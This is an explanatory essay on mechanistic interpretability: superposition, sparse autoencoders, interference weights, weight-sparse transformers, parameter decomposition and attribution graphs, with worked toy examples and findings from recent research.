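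For a single neuron, *g* is at most the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. The invented car unit has two weights of 2, so its *g* is 4. If someone predicts 1 for both the window and the wheel but the true values are 0.9, the predicted output is 1 and the true output is 0.6, so two errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.4. But the same unit can remove errors. If there is no window and the wheel is 0.1 when the prediction was 0, the output is still 0, because ReLU discards both totals. Inhibition removes echoes in the curve detectors in the same way. The bound may therefore be far too high for ordinary photographs, and only measurements on a particular network can show by how much.

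Testing the top label directly avoids this multiplication. If a test with well-chosen images is right 95% of the time, its accuracy is the same whether there are five labels underneath or five hundred. If its mistakes are independent of those in the weight-based argument, the chance that the test is wrong and the five-label chain also contains an error is 0.05 × 0.23, or about 1%. However, the test covers only the kinds of image somebody thought of, and examining the weights was supposed to help with the rest.

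When testing the top layer directly would take too much work, testing a lower layer still helps. Suppose that *g* is 1.5 and researchers have checked the third layer's labels well enough to reduce the error there to 0.02. The bound is then 0.05 at the fourth layer and just under 0.10 at the fifth, instead of 0.26. It makes sense to test the highest layer for which good test images are still easy to make. In InceptionV1, that layer is probably close to 3b, which contains curve detectors.

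## Can the weights be read when features share neurons?

Testing labels one at a time requires a neuron for each label to describe, but in InceptionV1 a feature can have its own neuron in one layer and not in the next. For example, layer 4c has a car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

This network had a clean car neuron and only afterwards mixed cars with dogs, so its polysemantic neurons didn't arise because the calculations for the two overlapped from the start. Olah and colleagues think the network mixes them because superposition uses fewer neurons. A later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

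### Five features in four neurons

Imagine a layer of four neurons, each of which detects one breed of dog. No neuron is left for cars, so a car adds 0.5 to all four:

$$n_1 = \text{poodle} + 0.5\,\text{car}, \qquad n_2 = \text{beagle} + 0.5\,\text{car}$$

$$n_3 = \text{collie} + 0.5\,\text{car}, \qquad n_4 = \text{husky} + 0.5\,\text{car}$$

The next layer recovers cars and poodles with two neurons of its own:

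$$\text{car\_out} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 - 1), \qquad \text{poodle\_out} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2)$$

| Photograph | $n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4$ | car_out | poodle_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| poodle and car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| poodle and beagle | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scheme handles single objects correctly. But a poodle next to a car makes the car signal too strong, and a poodle next to a beagle activates the car neuron while the poodle goes undetected. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

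Real layers have more room than this. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. If the car feature added 0.1 to each of 100 neurons instead of 0.5 to each of four, its overlap with any one breed would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but there would be 100 of these overlaps.

### What a shared neuron does to the reading

The weight from $n_1$ to car_out is 1. Someone who has labelled $n_1$ "poodle" will conclude that poodles are evidence of cars. Including the other three weights makes this misreading worse, because a car then seems to consist of several dogs. The label "poodle or car" is more accurate, but the reader still can't tell from it which of the two meanings the weight is for.

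Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately. With a third such neuron in the chain, there are 125 routes from one meaning to another.

In his 2022 essay, Olah writes that interpretable features would give a network the ultimate kind of modularity, because one could think about each parameter independently, as the link between two features. Superposition removes this modularity, which he thinks makes a network much harder, but not impossible, to reverse engineer.

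Shared neurons also make the chain of labels unreliable. Suppose a researcher tries to justify the label "car" on car_out by looking at its four inputs. All four are named after dog breeds, and each name has passed a test, since photographs of poodles do excite $n_1$. Every label has evidence behind it, yet together they give a false account of how the network detects cars. Testing each label separately was the most straightforward way out of the regress, but it helps only if the tests find all of a neuron's meanings and the reader can tell which meaning each weight serves.

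In 2020, Olah and colleagues saw two ways to deal with polysemantic neurons. Researchers could "unfold" a trained network, turning each polysemantic neuron into several pure features, or they could train networks without such neurons from the start. Researchers have since done a good deal of work on both approaches.

### New variables from a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder attempts the unfolding. It takes a layer's activations *x*, converts them into a longer list of feature activations *f*, and tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

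$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ keeps the feature activations from going below zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, the pattern it adds to the neurons when it is active. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, *S* is a penalty for having many or large active features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The TopK variety replaces the penalty with a rule that only the *k* largest feature activations survive.

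In the toy layer, a photograph of a car produces the activations (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A dictionary with only the four breeds would have to represent this as half a poodle, half a beagle, half a collie and half a husky. If *S* adds up the feature activations, the penalty is 2. A fifth feature that adds 0.5 to every neuron could represent the same photograph with a single activation of 1, reducing the penalty to 1. Training therefore favours a car feature, even without labels for cars.

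The new variables need new instructions. The virtual weight from a feature to car_out is the feature's direction multiplied by car_out's incoming weights. For the car feature, this is 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2, and for each breed it is 1. The line of code becomes

$$\text{car\_out} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\text{car} + \text{poodle} + \text{beagle} + \text{collie} + \text{husky} - 1)$$

This is easier to read, because the largest weight now comes from a variable called "car". But the breeds still have positive weights, even though a poodle is no evidence of a car. Training could not have set them all to zero, because the car direction is half the sum of the four breed directions. Its virtual weight is therefore always half the sum of theirs. For the car feature to have a weight of 2, the breeds' weights must add up to 4.

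These leftovers are interference weights, and the toy layer has them even though its dictionary is perfect. Dictionaries for real networks are not perfect.

### Are these the network's own variables?

The toy layer has five features by construction. Nobody knows the right number for a real layer, so a researcher has to choose the dictionary's size. That choice and the random seed that determines the starting weights both affect which features the dictionary ends up with.

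Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) study dictionary size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from one dictionary into another. Adding some features from the larger dictionaries improved the smaller ones, so the smaller ones must have been incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features has a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 has nothing similar.

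A larger dictionary may cover more of what a network represents, but more of its features may be combinations of simpler ones. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, but a blue square activates two of them. With nine features such as "blue square", only one has to be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty is lower with the nine. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues fitted a second autoencoder to the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

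The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so "Einstein" may be more than their sum. Still, Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Similarly, a decompiler that let users set the number of variables might produce useful output at several settings, but there would be no reason to assume that one of them recovered the original program.

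The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and matched the features of the resulting dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features had good labels, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

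A later study makes the disagreement look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, features reappeared about 75% of the time, with many recurring nearly every time and a smaller group almost never. That figure isn't directly comparable with 30% or 42%, because the models and dictionaries differ. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones and responded mostly to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

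Taken together, the unstable features also covered roughly the same subspace in every run, so the change-of-basis objection applies again on a smaller scale. But the subspace's effective dimension is around 60% of the layer's, so the runs' agreement on it narrows down the individual features only a little.

McCann cited the finding that labels score about as well on random networks as on trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reported this result for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The gap between the trained models and their randomised copies narrowed in the larger models. One possible reason for the similar scores is that text is already sparse, since any particular concept turns up only occasionally, and a random network preserves this sparsity.

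The features themselves differed, however. In the trained models, they became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the network had learned more abstract concepts, but this didn't happen in the random copies. Heap and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger objection to the scores than to the dictionaries.

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of the same size to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds of dictionary recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction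 was very weak evidence that the features were right.

Korznikov and colleagues also fitted partly random dictionaries to real language models, for instance by forcing each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These did about as well as ordinary dictionaries on tests of labels (0.87 against 0.90) and of targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). A similarity of 0.8 leaves some room for learning, because a direction can combine 0.8 of its random starting point with 0.6 of something learned ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). So the features in these dictionaries were not simply random, but the usual tests are too easy to pass.

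Results were worst for rare features in several of these studies. The dictionaries for artificial data mostly missed them, and GPT-2's unstable features were rarer than its stable ones. This is a problem because the main reason for reading weights was to learn about inputs that ordinary tests don't cover, and rare features are likely to matter for those inputs.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

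A language model's tokens are already known, so they don't raise the doubts that apply to dictionaries. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in 2026, uses tokens as the variables in its study of interference. Its model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation step, so the virtual weights are exact products of its matrices.

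The researchers fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP layer, then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, features and logits (the scores for each possible next token). In the table below, "token" also covers the 1,024 positions a token can occupy, for a total of 5,120 possible inputs. The counts follow from these sizes and the model's four attention heads.

| What the virtual weights connect | Number |
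|---|---|
| Current token to logits | 21.0 million |
| Current token to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of tokens, to set how much one attends to the other | 104.9 million |
| Earlier tokens to logits, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Earlier tokens to features, through attention | 83.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. Training can't have set all of these independently. For example, there are 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, that lead directly from the current token to the next one, but the transformer builds them from two matrices that together contain only 2 × 4,096 × 256 numbers, or about 2.1 million. As in the toy layer, getting some of the weights right forces others to take values that serve no purpose.

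### Why does "IN" point to "utions"?

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A person reading the weights as code would expect mainly "utions" after "IN".

The model still gets the word right because it adds up the scores from three paths. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". Any one path alone would therefore give the wrong prediction, but all three score "E" fairly highly, so it has the highest total.

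The researchers use two measures to separate working connections from interference. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. They estimate how far those probabilities would move if the weight were gone, and for a weight *w* that leads directly to the logit of token *j* this comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1 - p_j)\right]$$

where *s* is the activation at the start of the connection, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token *j*, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training text. Suppose that *s* is 1 and compare a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.001 with a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.0045 and the second of 0.105. The smaller weight is more than 20 times as effective, because adding to the score of a token that has almost no chance changes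 very little.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove it. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, the change in loss on one token of text is

$$\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct next token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the second weight in the example, this is about 0.79 when token *j* is correct and −0.21 when it isn't. If *j* is correct 30% of the time, the average is 0.09, so the weight helps on average even though it hurts on most tokens. If *j* is never correct, as with "utions" after "IN", a positive weight can only hurt.

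The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

### Size is a poor guide

Weights of all sizes included both helpful and harmful ones. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the tokens that make up Chinese characters, as expected. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script, and these weights were interference.

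The largest positive weights were even more misleading for a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. They come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature tracks position. But each position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancel. Earlier tokens typical of code make the feature fire, through attention. Its weight from the line-break token is weakly positive, and some of its strongest weights are negative ones from other kinds of blank space, which stop it from firing on those tokens.

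Effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight was helpful or harmful. In each of the six groups of weights, the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Among the less effective weights, however, effectiveness couldn't separate helpful from harmful.

### Can researchers just delete the interference?

Many virtual weights do almost nothing. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, which the researchers round up to 0.1. The trained model's loss is about 4.9 nats lower than that of a model that guesses uniformly among the tokens, so removing 85% of the virtual weights undoes about 1.4% of that improvement.

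Fifteen percent of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. When the researchers cut the virtual weights to roughly the transformer's parameter count, the model's performance suffered badly.

A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and tens of percent still passed a strict statistical test, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, and reaching 99% takes 13.6% of the weights.

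The researchers blame the choice of variables. The same calculation can need many weights with one set of variables and few with another. If 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 others begin them, connecting each ending to each beginning takes a million weights. Adding one intermediate variable for "a word has just ended" would reduce that to 2,000. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet found a set of variables that makes even this tiny model sparse.

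Both measures also depend on the text used to compute them. A weight counts as interference if it does nothing useful on the training data, but it is still in the network when the input is unusual. In a strange enough text, the weight from "IN" to "utions" might change the result. Leaving such weights out therefore makes the description clearer for ordinary behaviour but less accurate for rare behaviour. The reader also has to sample hundreds of millions of tokens to find out which weights to read.

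Interference also occurs in larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many virtual weights connecting pairs of features that never fired together in millions of tokens. This was their original reason for using attribution graphs to trace one prompt at a time instead of reading all the weights at once.

### Training a network with mostly zero weights

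The other approach is to train a network whose weights are readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. When neurons have so few connections, a feature can't easily be spread across many of them, which discourages superposition.

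They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on its task collapsed.

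The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

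This circuit looks like a short program with two variables, "is a quote" and "which quote". Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have understood it without data from the task.

A second circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets, so the model must track how deeply lists are nested. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over the preceding text. Two brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading a program should allow this kind of prediction. However, this circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest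 of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect to build leading models this way. They studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes.

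Understanding a readable network also doesn't by itself show how an ordinary model works. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate activations between a readable sparse model and an ordinary one. They edited the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

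*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites a replication by Drori, who found that circuits from weight-sparse models can be compact and readable without being faithful to what the model computes. Gao and colleagues agree that freezing activations at their averages is an imperfect test, and say they would need some form of causal scrubbing to be fully confident.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

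Dictionaries divide up a network's activations and then work out the weights between the pieces. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. A small matrix shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the first component alone produces the output, (3, 3). For the input (1, −1), the second alone produces the output, (1, −1). If these are the only kinds of input the network receives, each input uses just one component but all four entries of the original matrix. The components are then better candidates for separate instructions than the individual weights.

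Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2025, called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It searches for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible active on any one input and each as simple as possible. A simple component involves few of the network's matrices and has low rank, meaning it acts on few independent directions. Both components in the example have rank one.

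Later the same year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into rank-one pieces and estimates how much each piece matters by removing pieces at random. This made the approach more robust and easier to scale, and follow-up work has extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2. A related method, local loss landscape decomposition, looks for groups of parameters that together explain how the loss on each example changes with the weights.

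These methods don't need to assume that neurons are the variables, and they account for the actual weights instead of training a different network. But whether there are "few active on any one input" again depends on the set of inputs. In the small example, an input of (1, 0) would use both components, so whether the division is natural depends on the data. Splitting the weights also doesn't remove interference. A component in one layer still reaches a component in the next through the limited space of the residual stream, and the Anthropic team expects the virtual weights between them to have much the same problem.

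## How far back can a language model's features be traced?

A learned dictionary provides features, but it doesn't explain how the model computes them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 talk at Stanford, Batson, who leads the circuits work at Anthropic, describes a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fires for the bridge's name in several languages, for pictures of it, and for a sentence about driving from San Francisco to Marin, a route that crosses it. Batson found this discovery unsatisfying because it didn't show how the model recognises the bridge or what it does with that information.

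*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to trace features back using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on a single prompt. Researchers build the graph by starting from an output token and working back to the input tokens.

### Building an attribution graph

The first step is to find features that can stand in for the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In symbols,

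$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ lists the feature activations there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the attempt to reproduce the MLP's output. JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. On average, only 88 and 235 of these features were active on any one token.

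Replacing the MLP layers with the features produces what the team calls a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the team kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to any particular output.

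So for each prompt the researchers build a local replacement model, with three adjustments:

- They add back the difference between each MLP layer's real output and its reconstruction. In the graph, these differences appear as error nodes.
- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values they had in the original model.
- They do the same for the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale.

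The error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the matching output isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The adjustments make the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. If a source feature *s* has activation $a_s$, its effect on a target *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where the weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. Imagine that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node contributes 0.8. The total is 4, of which half comes from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital" and 20% from something the dictionary missed. The researchers can then do the same sum for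 "Texas", and so on back to the tokens.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links, so the last step is pruning. To measure each node's influence, the researchers take the absolute values of the effects on each node, rescale them to add up to 1, and multiply them along each path to the output. If "say Austin" supplies 40% of the input to the output "Austin", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", that path gives "Texas" an influence of 20%. With the default settings, dropping the least influential nodes makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces how much of the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so people group features with similar roles by hand.

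### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the paper behind Batson's talk, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. These are the main groups of features in the graph and the evidence for their labels:

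| Group | Evidence for the label | Effect in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| capital | Several features fire most on the word "capital". Others also fire on words for it in other languages. | Activates "say a capital" |
| Texas | The features fire on various Texas subjects, such as the state's law and government, and aren't specific to Dallas or Austin. | Promotes "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" |
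| say a capital | One feature promotes the names of US state capitals. Another often fires just before the name of a country's capital. | Promotes "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" |
| say Austin | One feature fires on landmarks in central Texas, but the token it promotes most is "Austin". | Promotes "Austin" |

Two more groups of features, "Dallas" and "state", relate to those words in the prompt. The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state". So the graph contains the two steps a person would expect, plus a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

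No single feature here means "Texas". The researchers grouped several narrower features because the differences between them don't matter for this prompt. They also considered a feature's place in the graph when deciding whether it belonged in a group such as "say Austin", which introduces some of the circularity that affects labels based on weights.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before testing them on the original model, which makes the tests more convincing. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the activations of "Texas" and "say Austin" fell, while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital" instead, the model continued with something other than a capital.

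They then took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland and used them to replace "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain these answers, so there must be an intermediate step that later parts of the model use. Replacements that weren't US states had to be amplified more to change the answer, so they may not fit the original circuit as well.

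The model may not need every step in the diagram. At Batson's talk, someone suggested that simple word statistics could explain the answer. Batson replied that the words "capital" and "Dallas" would probably be enough to get "Austin", and that some of the links in the graph were pretty weak.

### Where the trace stops

Ideally, a trace ends at an input token, which needs no more interpretation than a pixel value. The graph has no deeper explanation for the link from "Dallas" to "Texas" because the link represents a fact the model has stored, like an entry in a lookup table. Tracing back to the tokens completes the causal account, but it doesn't verify the labels given to the features in between.

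A trace also stops at every error node, because these nodes affect features but have no inputs of their own. Nobody can interpret them, either. Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to a graph's nodes that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on the influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the tokens rather than at error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

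The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If 80% of the input to each node comes from features or tokens, then 64% of the influence remains after two steps back and 33% after five. Cross-layer transcoders reduce these losses by shortening paths. On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capitals and countries, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when the researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer. At 80% per step, about 60% of the influence would remain over the shorter path and about 44% over the longer one. On the "telephone" prompt, the separate transcoders had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

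The shorter paths may misrepresent the original model, however. When a prompt mentioned Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing one another. The cross-layer version replaced a long chain of Copenhagen features with features in the first layer and no longer showed the mutual reinforcement. If the original model relies on this reinforcement, the simpler graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

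Unusual prompts produce the most error nodes. In one example, someone asked for malware in mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to go beyond ordinary testing.

The third stopping place is attention. A graph includes the information that moved from one token to another, but doesn't explain why the model moved it. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output. But the graph doesn't explain how attention picked out a word that had followed "Aunt" before, which is the important step.

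Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph shows that the model answered "B" because of information near option B, but omits how it knew that 1945 was correct. The team later found three features that fire on correct answers and confirmed through interventions that they matter, but much of the team's account remains conjecture. The team says that in many cases the missing attention step makes the graphs "essentially useless".

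Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Prompts of more than about a hundred tokens were too long for their method, which also lost information at each step in long chains of reasoning.

When tracing works, it can correct the researchers' expectations. They expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose a rhyme only at the end of a line. Instead, the graph for one couplet had features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. Changing those features changed how the line ended. The team found such features in only about half the poems it examined, either because the model doesn't always plan ahead or because the dictionary missed the relevant features.

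### Does the original model work like its replacement?

To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on downstream features. They compared the size of each effect with the influence the graph predicted. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

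Some of this agreement is almost automatic. Suppose feature *A* excites *B*, and *B* excites *C*. With attention fixed, *A* acts on *B* through known linear weights, so inhibiting *A* is nearly certain to lower *B*. We learn more from checking whether *C* and the model's output change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the output as the most important check.

A harder test makes the same small change to the original model and the local replacement model and compares the results. One layer later, the effects on the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators partly caused this. They also kept attention fixed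 in both models, so the test couldn't detect differences caused by changes in attention.

Larger dictionaries didn't solve this. They reproduced the original's activations more accurately, but their responses to changes were slightly less faithful in direction and worse in size. A dictionary can therefore reproduce a model's activations more accurately without better matching how the model computes them.

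The success of the Dallas experiments is compatible with these results because those experiments tested less demanding predictions. The researchers changed whole groups of features, often by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, and checked whether the effects were in the predicted direction. They also generally chose the range of layers where the change had the most effect. A prediction such as "without Texas, Austin becomes less likely" can be right even if a prediction about the exact activation of one feature ten layers later would be badly wrong.

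Their experiments on addition show how rough the agreement can be. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. Some estimate the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. When the researchers reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

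### One run or the whole program?

If a neural network is a program, an attribution graph is more like a log of one run than a listing of the code. Consider this line:

`if name_is_known: answer() else: refuse()`

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A log of what happens for "Michael Jordan" would include the answer but not the branch for refusing. Attribution graphs have the same limitation because they normally show only active features, so the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", to find this circuit.

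The weights in the graph are also specific to the prompt. Suppose an attention head would pass on "Dallas" with a weight of 2 if it gave that token all its attention. If the head gives the token 60% of its attention in one sentence and 10% in another, the weights in the two graphs are 1.2 and 0.2. Both graphs may be correct, but neither contains the rule that sets the percentage.

Researchers also cannot simply combine many logs into one program, because the variables change from one log to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature covers only some contexts, and the features in larger dictionaries were even narrower. Grouping features by hand makes each graph readable, but groups with the same name in different graphs may contain different features.

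The alternative is to read global weights, the virtual weights between features, which stay the same on every prompt. The team tried this and found interference. For a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

Since interference weights often join features that never fire together, the researchers adjusted each weight for how often its two features do. For a source feature *i* and a target feature *j* with virtual weight $V_{ij}$, the adjusted weight is

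$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

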